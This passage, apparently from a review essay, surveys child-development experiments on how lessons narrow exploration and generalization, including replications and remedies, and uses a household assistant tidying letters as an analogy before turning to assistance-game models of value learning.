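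Age made a difference only among the Mayan children. Of the Mayan toddlers who received the lesson, the older half spent 85% of their time on the beeper and the younger half 49%, and the correlation between age and time on the beeper was 0.64. Among the American toddlers who received the lesson, the correlation was close to zero. Earlier research had found that adults speak directly to Mayan children more often as they get older, and Shneidman and colleagues suggest that this experience may change how the children interpret lessons.

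The tendency to treat a lesson as complete would then be at least partly learned, but the evidence for this is slight. The lesson group included only 17 Mayan children, and the researchers call the finding preliminary. They compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time, and they did not measure how much teaching each child had received. Age was also unrelated to how many kinds of action the children tried across the whole experiment. The older Mayan toddlers were clearly more absorbed by the beeper, but it is less clear that they had ruled out more of the toy's other possible functions.

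It seems unlikely that children simply become more single-minded with age. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 432 British and American children aged three to eleven who played with unfamiliar virtual toys. Older children switched between parts more often and were less likely to keep returning to the same part. These children were older than the toddlers and mostly lived in a very different setting, so the comparison is loose. But if the Mayan result holds up in a larger group, it will need a more specific explanation than age.

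### Copying is a different measure

Some imitation studies outside the usual Western samples have found that teaching makes little difference to what children do. These findings seem at first to conflict with the toy experiments.

Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward (2016), in *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age*, studied infants in a Yucatec Mayan village and an American city. Each infant had a direct lesson with new objects on one day and watched adults use different objects on another. The Mayan infants copied no more after the lesson than after watching. The American infants also showed no overall difference, although those who had the lesson first copied more across both visits. The researchers conclude that children do not automatically give more weight to information because it is taught to them directly.

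Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, tested 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou, China. An adult showed each child four objects, performing three pointless actions on each before the one that worked, so a child could copy up to twelve pointless actions. For example, the adult stroked a doorbell with a makeup brush before ringing it. For some children, the adult smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly, while for others she did none of this. Some children also had 30 seconds to play with each object first.

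| | Pointless actions copied, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Teaching cues, no earlier play | 10.26 |
| No teaching cues, no earlier play | 9.36 |
| Teaching cues, earlier play | 8.95 |
| No teaching cues, earlier play | 8.90 |
| No demonstration | 4.71 |

Children copied fewer pointless actions if they had already played with the objects, but the teaching cues made no reliable difference. Wang and Meltzoff suggest that Chinese parents tend to teach more formally, so their children may not expect a teacher to smile and chat. If so, the demonstration may still have looked like a lesson without the smile, since the adult still sat down with the child, performed odd actions in a fixed order, and handed over the object for the child's turn. Wang and Meltzoff had no Western group, so they could not directly test whether the cues matter less in China.

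Even if teaching cues have no effect on copying, they could affect exploration. An imitation score measures how closely a child copies what an adult showed, while exploration is measured by counting the other functions the child finds. A child could copy every stroke of the brush and then look for something new, or could ignore the brush and still assume that the doorbell only rings. Wang and Meltzoff list three proposed explanations for why children copy pointless actions: they may automatically take the actions to be necessary, want to bond with the adult, or want to follow what looks like a rule. None of these explanations requires the child to think about what the adult didn't do.

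The share of play spent on the demonstrated function can rise because a child stops looking for other functions, or just because the child enjoys the beep. *Early environments and exploration in the preschool years* (Bass and Bonawitz, 2024) combined play data from 278 American preschoolers and found signs that a child can concentrate on what the teacher showed without exploring less. In neighborhoods where the most common level of education was a high school diploma, children who spent more of their time on the demonstrated function tried fewer kinds of action. There was no such link in neighborhoods where the most common level was a college degree, although the difference between the two kinds of neighborhood was only borderline significant. The time that toddlers spent on the beeper is therefore weaker evidence about omission than the number of other things they tried.

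The findings on Mayan infants and toddlers may therefore be compatible. Lessons could fail to increase copying at 18 months and still reduce exploration in children a year or so older. Mayan children may start to treat lessons differently between those ages, which would fit the age effect among the toddlers. But the two studies differ in both age and measure, so comparing them can't show whether this happens.

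### What the children may have concluded

Shneidman and colleagues describe three things a child might conclude from a lesson about a single function: that the toy does nothing else, that this is the best way to play with it, or that this is the only way the child is allowed to play with it. A child might draw more than one of these conclusions at once. All three would keep a child at the squeaker, so researchers can't easily tell them apart by watching the child play.

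In the model of Bonawitz and colleagues, children are assumed to wonder how many functions the toy has. Shneidman and colleagues point out that the same mathematics works if children wonder how many ways of playing are permissible. The overhearing results don't show which question children were considering, because children would have behaved the same way in either case. A rule for another child would probably also apply to the child who overheard it, whereas a rule for the overhearing child's mother might not.

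Some details count against permission as the main explanation for the older children. In the first experiment, the experimenter invited every child to work out how the toy worked, which fits poorly with a rule against touching the rest of it. Shneidman and colleagues also cite work by Hyowon Gweon and others in which children rated a teacher lower for showing one of a toy's four functions than for showing another toy's only function. These children evidently cared whether the lesson matched what the toy could do. For toddlers, Shneidman and colleagues leave all three possibilities open.

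The difference matters little for a squeaky toy, but it would matter much more in the kitchen with the old letters. Suppose the assistant believes that the owner's tidying was a lesson. If it concludes that she cares about nothing else, it will treat the letters as safe to recycle. If it concludes that she cares most about a clear table, it may still give the letters some weight. If it concludes that it may do only what she showed it, it will leave the letters alone, because she never showed it what to do with them. This last inference would make the assistant less useful around the house, but it would keep the assistant from destroying something the owner treasured.

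### From toys to values

Bonawitz and colleagues inferred the children's beliefs from how they played, as did Shneidman and colleagues. Neither group reports asking the children what they believed. A child who suspects that a toy does more may still prefer to make it squeak. Asking "does it do anything else?" after the lesson would have helped, at least with the older children, although the question itself might have made them look for other functions.

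The children in the lesson groups also made a different mistake from the assistant in the kitchen, which sees a lesson where there was none. The children were right to think they were being taught. They missed other functions because the experimenter, as Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge, deceived them by showing one function when she knew there were four. Children mostly avoided the assistant's mistake when the adult talked about her own enjoyment or was busy on the phone, but those were obvious signals. People don't usually announce that they are tidying for their own benefit, and these experiments don't show what a child assumes when the signals are missing or mixed.

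A toy is also safe to explore. If a child pokes at the blue tube, the worst likely outcome is that nothing happens. An assistant that wonders whether the letters matter can't safely find out by throwing them away, so it has to ask or leave them alone until it knows more. The toy experiments measured how readily children try things. A learner that tries fewer things might also ask fewer questions, or it might just be more careful.

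Finally, learning what a toy does is different from learning what a person values. A child who decides that the toy does nothing besides squeak has not necessarily concluded anything about what the experimenter wants. These experiments came closest to involving a value when the experimenter said that she liked to make her toy squeak. Bonawitz and colleagues measured what the children then expected of the toy, but not what else they thought she might like.

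## Experiments on generalization: learning a word or a kind from a teacher's examples

A learner also has to decide how far to generalize from the examples someone shows. Suppose the owner of the kitchen puts three old photographs in a box and calls them keepsakes. Her assistant could conclude that a keepsake is an old photograph, or that it is anything old and personal, including the letters. Children face the same problem with almost every new word, and psychologists have used made-up words to test whether people generalize differently when a teacher picks the examples.

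### The suspicious coincidence

Suppose someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep." The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the next two feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings still fit, but "Dalmatian" now seems more likely, because a speaker choosing among all dogs would probably have included a poodle or a terrier. Xu and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call it a suspicious coincidence to see only Dalmatians if the word means "dog."

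Suppose a learner can see fifteen dogs, five of them Dalmatians, and initially thinks a new word is nine times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian." A speaker picking examples of the word at random would choose any particular Dalmatian one time in fifteen if the word meant "dog," and one time in five if it meant "Dalmatian." Each Dalmatian the speaker picks therefore shifts the odds toward the narrow meaning by a factor of three. The learner still favors "dog" by three to one after seeing one Dalmatian, but favors "Dalmatian" by three to one after three independent picks.

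Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with four-year-olds, who helped a puppet find its toys. After the experimenter named one toy, such as a green pepper, the children chose 31% of the toys from the wider category, such as other kinds of pepper. After she named three nearly identical toys, they chose only 13%. Children did not narrow the word in the same way when she named a single toy three times, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference.

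### Who picks the examples

The coincidence is suspicious only if someone who knows the word picked the examples. A learner who picks the second and third Dalmatians to match the first, and then hears that both are feps, should not be surprised that they are Dalmatians. In the example above, this learner should still favor "dog" by three to one.

In a longer paper, also called *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) tested this with adults and preschoolers. They used unfamiliar computer-drawn objects in broad categories that contained narrower ones. In the teacher condition, the experimenter pointed to an object, said "This is a fep!" and then named two others that looked very similar. In the learner condition, she named only the first object and asked, "Can you point to two other feps?" She promised the children a sticker if they got both right, so they picked close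 matches to be safe, and she told them they were correct.

Both groups therefore had essentially the same three examples. Those taught by the teacher applied the word only to other objects in the narrow category, while those who picked their own examples applied it to the broad category.

The study had only 14 adults and 24 children. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank (2016) estimated the effect at a Cohen's d of 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children, where 0.5 usually counts as medium. For adults, this means the odds of extending the word broadly were about fifteen times as high for people who picked their own examples. But the 95% confidence interval for adults ran from 0.01 to 2.97, so the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to enormous.

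The prediction also requires only strong sampling, not the full teaching assumption. A learner could narrow the word's meaning just because the speaker knew it, without believing that the speaker had chosen the most helpful examples. The study shows that people care whether the person choosing the examples knows what the word means, but it doesn't distinguish a teacher from someone who merely knows the meaning.

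### Five attempts to repeat the result

Lewis and Frank tried to repeat the study five times, always with adults. In the online versions, participants saw 30 objects, 15 in each of two shapes. The 15 objects of each shape came in three groups of five that differed in color and pattern. Some participants pressed a button to see two more examples of the new word, and others clicked on two objects of their choice and always heard that they were right.

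| Study | People analyzed | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, adults | 14 | 1.49 | 0.01 to 2.97 |
| Original, children | 24 | 1.21 | 0.19 to 2.23 |
| 1. Online | 195 | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.51 |
| 2. Online, with a picture of the teacher | 90 | 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.88 |
| 3. In person | 31 | 0.45 | −0.38 to 1.28 |
| 4. Online, with more uniform narrow categories | 140 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 1.03 |
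| 5. Same as the fourth, with a sample size set in advance | 347 | 0.71 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| All seven combined | | 0.53 | 0.28 to 0.78 |

All five results pointed in the predicted direction, but only the last two were statistically significant. The combined estimate is about a third of the original estimate for adults. By that estimate, the odds of extending the word broadly were about 2.6 times as high for people who picked their own examples as for people who learned from a teacher. Still, many people in each group did the opposite of what the theory predicts.

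Lewis and Frank warn against reading much into the link between more uniform objects and stronger results, even though the theory predicts a larger effect when the narrow categories stand out more. Their fourth and fifth experiments were identical, yet the estimates differ by 0.12, which is nearly the gap between the first and second, where they had changed several things.

The researchers also excluded 153 of the 500 participants in the largest experiment, including 63 who had picked their own examples and clicked on something outside the narrow category. Some of those 63 probably already suspected that the word had a broad meaning, so excluding them may have made the effect look smaller than it was. None of these five experiments included children, so the evidence that preschoolers respond to who picks the examples still comes only from the original 24.

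*Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* is one study that applies the same idea to grammar, where a learner may take the absence of a sentence pattern as a sign that the pattern is wrong.

Everyone in that study learned from the same sentences, but some saw them as coming from a speaker of the language and others as feedback on their own guesses.

### Whether the examples appear together

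Another challenge offers a different explanation for why three similar examples lead people to give a word a narrower meaning. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, suggest that people who see three Dalmatians side by side compare them, then notice and remember the details they share. People could do this without reasoning about how anyone picked the dogs. If this explanation is right, the narrowing should disappear when the dogs appear one at a time, as they usually do in everyday life.

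Spencer and colleagues tested this with 58 adults, using pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The percentages are the share of pictures from the wider category that people chose, such as pictures of other dog breeds after seeing Dalmatians.

| How the examples appeared | After one example | After several similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, adults, three together | 76% | 9% |
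| Original experiment, children, three together | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer's first experiment, three together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer's second, three in turn | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer's third, six in turn | 40% | 52% |

When the examples appeared one at a time, people generalized more broadly from three than from one. Six examples should have made the coincidence even more suspicious, but people still didn't narrow the word's meaning.

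Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, traced much of this to the order of the questions. In 12 experiments with 50 adults each, they reproduced both the original result and the reversal. People who saw the single example first narrowed the word's meaning after seeing three examples, whether the three appeared together or one at a time. People who saw the three examples first showed no narrowing or a slight reversal. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had just seen three Dalmatians treated the single Dalmatian as a fourth example.

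Timing still seems to matter somewhat. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalyzed the data from those 12 experiments, looking separately at the questions people answered first. People generalized more narrowly when they saw more examples, and more broadly when they saw the examples one at a time. Caplan found no sign that either effect depended on the other.

Researchers also disagree about why learners narrow a word's meaning after three similar examples. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2021) built a model of attention and memory that fits Spencer's results better than a Bayesian model does. Caplan's model produces the same narrowing without comparing every possible meaning. So a learner who narrows a word's meaning may not be thinking about the speaker.

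These objections are weaker against the comparison between a teacher's examples and the learner's own, because both groups saw the same objects. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that memory and perception don't straightforwardly explain the difference between the groups. If anything, people who had to find two close matches themselves probably compared the objects more carefully, which should have made them generalize more narrowly, not more broadly.

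### When teaching widens generalization

Natural pedagogy suggests that a lesson can also have the opposite effect, because children assume that what a teacher shows them is true of a whole kind of thing. In *Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play*, Butler and Markman (2010) tested this with 64 three- and four-year-olds and a small wooden block, magnetic at one end, that they called a "blicket."

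After each child had learned the name, the experimenter began tidying up. With half the children, he said "Look, watch this!" and deliberately picked up some paperclips with the block. With the others, he seemed to drop the block on the paperclips by accident and said "Oops!" He then brought out ten blocks that looked identical but weren't magnetic, called them blickets too, and left the child to play for a minute. Children who expected all blickets to be magnetic should have been surprised and kept trying, more so than children who thought the first block was a fluke.

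Butler and Markman repeated the experiment with another 64 children. This time the experimenter said "Wow!" in both conditions, in case "Oops!" had put children off, and picked up about the same number of paperclips in each.

| | Deliberate demonstration | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds: average attempts to pick up paperclips | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| Four-year-olds: average seconds spent trying | 47 | 25 |
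| Three-year-olds who tried at all | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Repeat, four-year-olds: average attempts | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Repeat, four-year-olds: average seconds | 41 | 21 |
| Repeat, three-year-olds who tried at all | 12 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The children persisted much more after the deliberate demonstration, which suggests they expected the other blickets to work. They might also have thought picking up paperclips was the game the experimenter wanted them to play. Saying "Wow!" made the accident sound happier but didn't make it look like something to copy.

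Butler and Markman also point out that the experimenter was both acting deliberately and teaching, so either could have made the difference. Later work tried to separate the two. In the six experiments in Butler's dissertation, *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference*, 312 preschoolers saw the same evidence presented as an accident, a deliberate action or a lesson, and how it was presented strongly affected what they inferred.

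Teaching may strengthen this kind of inference without being necessary for it. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) note in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* that children sometimes treat almost any confident, deliberate action with a new object as the proper way to use it, even if nobody is teaching them. So a child watching a literal human may also turn one action into a general rule.

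### How both can be true

Butler and Markman's result is compatible with the finding that lessons limit exploration, although they present it as a reply to that finding. The children with the squeaky toy looked for fewer functions that the experimenter hadn't shown them. The children with the blickets kept trying the demonstrated function on new objects. Butler and Markman call this exploration, but they didn't count how many other uses the children tried. A child could easily believe both that every blicket is magnetic and that blickets do nothing else.

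The word experiments need not conflict with the blicket experiment, though they may seem harder to reconcile because both concern how many objects a lesson covers. The ten new blocks looked the same as the first one and had the same name, and people who learned a word from a teacher also readily extended it to close matches. They held back only from less similar objects, and Butler and Markman never offered the children a blicket of a different shape. The comparison groups also differed. Children who saw an accident had little reason to expect the same of other blocks, whereas people who picked their own examples at least knew that the word applied to all three.

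The teaching assumption can explain all these patterns. If only one blicket were magnetic, a helpful teacher would not teach that it was magnetic without saying that this was unusual, so the learner extends the property to other blickets. If blickets also did something else, she would have shown that too, so the learner stops considering other properties. And if "fep" meant any dog, she would have included a poodle, so the learner draws the boundary around Dalmatians. This explanation fits the results but remains untested as a whole, because none of these experiments measured all three inferences in the same people.

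### What this predicts for a learner of values

Suppose the owner teaches her assistant by putting three pieces of junk mail in the recycling. If the assistant reasons as these learners did, it will recycle junk mail in every room of the house and be less inclined to wonder what else she cares about, such as whether she wants the envelopes shredded first.

Whether the letters are safe depends on whether the examples show what to recycle or what to keep. Three pieces of junk mail suggest that the assistant should recycle junk mail, not paper in general, so interpreting the category narrowly protects the letters. But if the owner teaches the assistant what to keep by showing it three photographs, a narrow interpretation leaves the letters out, and the assistant may throw them away. A cautious learner would therefore interpret what it may destroy narrowly and what it should protect broadly,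 whatever the examples suggest.

The assistant can also make the opposite mistake and generalize too far if the owner was not teaching. If she threw out a magazine because she had spilled coffee on it, an assistant that took this for a lesson might conclude that magazines in general are rubbish.

The assistant might also extend the rule to other people. Butler and Markman cite studies in which 14-month-olds watched an adult convey disgust at an object as if teaching them about it. The infants treated the disgust as a fact about the object and expected other people to react the same way. This is a sensible way to learn words, since a word is useful only if other people share its meaning, but a much riskier way to learn values. The owner's brother may want to keep all his old magazines, and the assistant can't learn that from what she does with hers.

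## Experiments on what makes taught children explore again

A learner that has drawn the wrong conclusion from a lesson can still correct it if it keeps exploring. The squeaky toy had three other functions for children to discover, but those who got a full lesson found fewer than one on average. Researchers have since tried several ways of teaching children something without discouraging them from exploring further.

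If children explore less because they assume they are being taught, a child who doubts any part of that assumption, such as the teacher's knowledge or helpfulness, should explore more, even after the same demonstration. But a new kind of lesson can also increase exploration for reasons unrelated to the teacher, for example by giving the child practice with the toy. The difference matters because a remedy that changes what a learner believes about the teacher could plausibly work for values as well as toys, while one that just makes a toy more inviting might not.

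### A teacher who has left things out before

In 2014, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and colleagues published two experiments on teachers who tell the truth but not the whole truth, which MIT News describes in *The whole truth*. Six- and seven-year-olds first played with a toy until they had found everything it did. Some had a toy with four buttons, which worked a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music. Others had a toy that looked nearly the same but had only the wind-up button. All the children then watched a puppet teacher show a puppet student only the wind-up mechanism. Those who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher as much less helpful than the other children did. Gweon and Asaba's *Order Matters* reports a Cohen's d of 1.1 for this difference, a large effect.

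The second experiment measured exploration in six-year-olds. The children again learned what a toy did and then saw the teacher demonstrate it completely or incompletely. The teacher then brought out a new toy with four functions and showed only one. Children explored the new toy more broadly if the teacher had left things out the first time.

Both groups saw the same demonstration of the new toy, so the demonstration can't explain the difference. The children differed in whether they trusted the teacher to show them everything. The same puppet taught both times, so they may have come to doubt lessons in general and not just him. Either way, they behaved much as Shafto and colleagues suggested a learner could, by judging how helpful a teacher is from his examples.

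However, the children could notice the omission only because they already knew what the first toy did. The assistant in the kitchen would have to learn about the letters in some other way, perhaps by hearing the owner ask where they had gone. That would be too late for those letters, but the assistant could become more careful with other things the owner hadn't mentioned.

Younger children have more trouble noticing that a lesson is incomplete. Gweon and Asaba showed children videos of an adult discovering that a toy had either one function or four. A puppet then said that it knew all about the toy and showed Elmo one function. Each child rated two teachers, one who had shown the toy's only function and one who had left out three. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds rated the incomplete teacher lower whichever teacher they saw first, but the 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had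 seen the complete teacher first. In a last experiment, 32 four-year-olds saw both teachers before choosing between them, and they preferred the complete one.

If the younger children were just more forgiving, the order shouldn't have mattered. Gweon and Asaba suggest that younger children find it hard to think of what else the teacher could have shown. Similarly, children under six often accept the sentence "the boy ate some cookies" when he ate all of them, but five-year-olds do better if they have recently heard someone use "all" where it applies.

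Toddlers already explore less after a lesson, so for several years children seem to rely on lessons being complete without reliably noticing when one isn't. But this compares exploration with judgment. Gweon and Asaba asked children to judge teachers and did not measure whether a four-year-old who notices an omission then explores more.

### A teacher who didn't know

A teacher may also leave something out because she doesn't know about it. *Didn’t know, or didn’t show?* (Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon, 2017) tested whether children take this into account. The final sample was 24 children with an average age of five. Each child first tried all four buttons on a toy, which played two songs, a beep and a crackling noise. The child then watched videos of a teacher exploring the same toy until a student walked in and asked how it worked. Some teachers had found all four functions by then, and one had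 found only the beep. To give the children a standard for comparison, the first video always showed a teacher who knew all four functions and demonstrated them all.

| What the teacher knew | What she showed | Average rating out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the beep | The beep | 11.5 |
| All four functions | The beep | 7.8 |
| All four functions | The beep and the noise | 11.9 |
| All four functions | The two songs | 12.1 |

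Seventeen of the 24 children rated the teacher who knew only the beep above the one who knew everything and showed only the beep. They had to work out what each teacher knew by watching her explore. They also rated teachers higher for showing two functions instead of one, but not for showing the songs, which other children had rated as cooler. The sample was small, and the researchers had excluded another seven children who placed each teacher below the previous one.

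These judgments are close to those a Bayesian model would produce. *Not by number alone*, an earlier study of adults, models a teacher's quality as how carefully they chose what to show, given what they knew.

However, a student can forgive a teacher without relying on her lesson. A student taught only about the beep knows equally little whether the teacher was ignorant or withholding, and has equally good reason to try the other buttons. The theory therefore predicts more exploration after a lesson from someone who obviously doesn't know the whole toy, but Bass and colleagues measured only ratings. This gap matters for values because an owner who hasn't noticed that she treasures her letters is like the teacher who knew only about the beep.

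Leaving something out can also be good teaching. Bass and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gweon, Shafto and Schulz that used a toy with 20 buttons, only three of which worked. Children preferred a teacher who showed just those three to one who also pressed the 17 useless buttons, provided that the student already expected most buttons to do nothing. The shorter lesson was better because the student could infer that the remaining buttons did nothing. An assistant that doesn't share its owner's expectations can't fill in what the owner leaves out.

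### Asking instead of telling

A teacher can also direct a child to part of a toy by asking about it. Yu and colleagues (2018) tested this with 180 children aged four to six. Chwee describes the four versions of their experiment in *Effects of Pedagogical Questioning on Singaporean Young Children’s Learning of Novel Categories*. An experimenter introduced a toy to the child and to a helper who supposedly didn't understand how it worked. In the instruction version, the experimenter told the child, "Push this button to see what happens," and pressed it herself. In another version, she asked the child, "What happens if you push this button?" In a third, she asked the helper this question while the child listened. In the last, the helper asked the experimenter.

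Children were more likely to learn what the button did when the experimenter gave an instruction or asked the question than when the helper asked it. Children who heard the experimenter's question also explored more and found more new functions than those who got the instruction. It made no difference whether she asked the children or the helper. Her question therefore taught the function about as reliably as an instruction, without the usual reduction in exploration.

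Yu and colleagues attribute this to what the child infers about the teacher. When someone who knows the answer asks about a button, the button is probably worth trying. The child may also wonder why the teacher asked instead of telling, and conclude that there is more to find. On this account, the child still thinks the teacher is knowledgeable and helpful, but no longer thinks she is trying to show everything.

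The question also changed the task, because the child had to press the button, whereas the experimenter pressed it in the instruction version. Children may have explored more simply because they had made the first discovery themselves. The helper's question is a partial check on this, because it also left the button to the child but did not have the same double benefit. So it matters who asks, at least for learning what the button does. It is less clear how much of the extra exploration came from the question and how much from the missing demonstration. An experiment in which the teacher asked the question and then pressed the button herself would help separate the two.

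Chwee looked for the same benefit in 30 Singaporean children aged five to seven, who looked through picture cards to work out how two kinds of robot differed. The difference was the shape of their feet. The teacher either told the children this or hinted at it by asking, "Which robot would be more likely to fall over?" Children who heard the question looked at an average of 11.1 of the 32 cards, compared with 10.6 for those who heard the answer. Chwee suggests that children in Singapore may be less used to adults who teach by asking. But with only seven or eight children in each group, the study could easily have missed a large effect.

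The owner of the kitchen could use questions too. If she opened a drawer and asked, "What in here do you think I'd want to keep?", she would signal that the drawer matters without implying that nothing else does, though she can only ask about drawers she thinks of.

### Saying that there may be more

The most direct remedy is for the teacher to say that the lesson is incomplete. Audrey Kittredge, David Klahr and Anna Fisher tested this in two experiments, which they summarized for a symposium of the American Educational Research Association. According to the association's *Sensitivity to Subtleties in Children's Early Learning and Teaching* (2015), children aged four to seven searched for toy animals in a miniature forest with many possible hiding places. One group started searching right away. A second group first watched the experimenter find an animal and heard her say, "Here's how you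 can find animals." A third group saw and heard the same thing, but the experimenter added that "there could be lots of other ways to find animals."

In both experiments, children who saw the plain demonstration found fewer animals in other kinds of hiding place than children who saw no demonstration. In the second experiment, so did children to whom the experimenter said only "Look" and "see?" So a lesson can narrow a search even if the teacher doesn't say that she is showing how to do the task. Children who heard about other ways found about as many animals as those who saw no demonstration.

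In *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*, a review of how teaching shapes culture, Burdett, Dean and Ronfard (2017) conclude from this work that the hint eliminated the loss of exploration caused by instruction. Kittredge and her colleagues write more cautiously that it "may mitigate this cost." The children who heard the hint did only marginally better than the plain demonstration group in the first experiment, and about the same in the second. Because the hint group was hard to tell apart from both of the other groups, the hint could have restored all of the lost exploration or only some of it.

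The hint leaves the demonstration unchanged and gives the child no reason to doubt the teacher's goodwill or her knowledge of her own method. It changes only whether the child should treat the lesson as complete. According to the theory, children play narrowly because they believe it is. But no group heard the hint without a demonstration, so it might simply have encouraged children to search harder. It could also have told them that they were allowed to search in their own way. Burdett and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, arguing that teachers use language to signal whether a learner should copy exactly or may adapt. They cite a study in which children copied pointless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it."

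A demonstration doesn't always reduce exploration. Kittredge and her colleagues mention a study of museum exhibits in which a demonstration made children explore one exhibit less but another more. Children seldom explored the second exhibit by themselves, so there was little exploration for the demonstration to reduce.

The hint requires less of the teacher than the other remedies do. Kittredge and her colleagues suggest that it could help even if the teacher doesn't know what the other solutions are. Similarly, the owner could tell her assistant, "I'm sure there are other things I'd mind losing," even if she couldn't name one. This would stop the assistant from treating her silence about letters as evidence that she wouldn't mind losing them, but the assistant still wouldn't know to ask about letters.

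### Letting the child find the first function

In all the toy experiments with a full demonstration, the teacher chose which function the child saw. Zsoldos and Király let some children find a function themselves and then spoke as if teaching it. They tested 148 children between four and six, using a toy with a squeaker, lights, a ladybug that climbed a tube, and a periscope with a turtle inside.

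The experimenter demonstrated a function of the toy to two groups of 32 children. She then told one group, "This is how this toy can be played with!", while with the other she broke off to deal with something else. Two more groups of 32 played until they discovered a function, and then she took the toy away. She told one of these groups, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and the other only "Super." The remaining 20 children played freely from the start. Everyone then had the toy to themselves for up to ten minutes.

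| Average per child | Shown a function, teaching words | Shown a function, interruption | Found a function, teaching words | Found a function, "Super" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | 4.44 | 6.16 | 5.75 | 6.09 |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Share of play spent on the first function | 52% | 29% | 53% | 43% |

Children who found the function themselves and then heard the teaching words spent as much of their time on it as children who had seen a demonstration, so they evidently took the words to mean that the function mattered. But they tried more kinds of action than the children who had seen a demonstration, and almost as many as those who heard no teaching words. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other, and that a lesson limits exploration only when it includes a demonstration.

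The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is mixed. The researchers had planned two comparisons for each measure, so they required a p-value below 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05. The group that got both the demonstration and the teaching words differed significantly from the other three in kinds of action (p = 0.006), but not in functions found (p = 0.044). Zsoldos and Király point out that they counted functions strictly, so a child who pressed the squeaker too lightly to make a sound got no credit for finding it.

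A further analysis grouped the children by whether they heard the teaching words, regardless of whether the experimenter had demonstrated anything. Those who heard the words tried 5.09 kinds of action on average, and those who didn't tried 6.12. This suggests that teaching language may reduce exploration somewhat even without a demonstration. However, the words made a difference to the number of functions children found only when there had been a demonstration. Zsoldos and Király treat this analysis as suggestive and put more weight on comparing the groups one by one.

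Those comparisons are also very uncertain. After adjusting for age, the researchers estimated that children who found a function and heard the teaching words tried 0.8 fewer kinds of action than children who played freely. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 fewer to 0.7 more, so the true effect could be zero, or nearly as large as the drop of 2.4 they estimated for the full demonstration.

The groups may also have differed in how much the children liked to explore. The researchers replaced ten children in the two discovery groups who were unwilling or unable to find a function, and five in the two demonstration groups who were too passive. The children who remained in the discovery groups had all shown they could explore this toy. That could explain part of their advantage over the children who saw a demonstration, though not the similarity between the two discovery groups.

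Of these changes, this one comes closest to altering only the task. The experimenter was just as knowledgeable and friendly, and she taught with the same words, but the children had already used the toy successfully. They also knew that she hadn't picked the function they found, so they had less reason to infer anything about the functions they hadn't seen. The word-learning experiments relied on the same difference between examples chosen by a teacher and examples chosen by the learners themselves. Zsoldos and Király's results fit both explanations. Testing children who practiced on a different toy before an ordinary demonstration would help show whether practice alone is enough.

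In the kitchen, the owner could similarly let the assistant tidy in its own way and then comment on what it did. If she says "yes, like that" when it recycles a receipt, she has approved one action that she didn't choose, and the assistant can't infer much from the things she hasn't commented on. But it might recycle the letters before she has commented on anything. To avoid this, it could put old papers in a box for her to check.

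## Theory: what a machine loses when it wrongly assumes it is being taught

Engineers have had a good reason to build machines that assume they are being taught. A person who knows that a robot is trying to work out what she wants can choose her actions to help it, and a robot that expects this help can learn more from each action. The mathematics supports this as long as the robot is right about how she chooses her actions, and it also shows what happens when the robot is wrong.

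### A game with a shared score

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the situation as a two-player game with a human and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Later papers often call it an assistance game. At the start, the human knows the reward function and the robot has only a prior over the possible ones. Both players then act, each seeing what the other does, and receive the same score, which depends on the human's reward function. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the human to teach, because learning and teaching both raise the shared score.

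The example with paperclips and staples shows when teaching is the human's better choice. Let x be the value of a paperclip to her and 1 − x the value of a staple. If she makes one of each, the robot then makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 51. If she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is worth 92x. One of each is therefore better than two paperclips when 92x is less than 51, or x is below about 0.554. By the same reasoning, it is better than two staples when x is above about 0.446. Someone acting as if she were alone would choose one of each only if x were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting as if alone is not always the human's best response, even to a robot that expects her to act that way.

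They also tested teaching in their map simulation, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The teacher passed through other valuable places as well as the best one. The robot did better on every measure after watching the teacher than after watching an expert.

In both cases, however, the robot was a literal learner that assumed the human was an expert acting alone. The human got better results by choosing actions that such a robot would interpret usefully. This is a good argument for teaching robots, but it doesn't show that a robot gains anything by assuming it is being taught.

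### What a robot gains by expecting a lesson

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) made the robot a pedagogic learner as well. They borrowed the circular model of teaching from Shafto and colleagues, with one change. Their human wants to get the job done, and informs the robot only as far as that helps.

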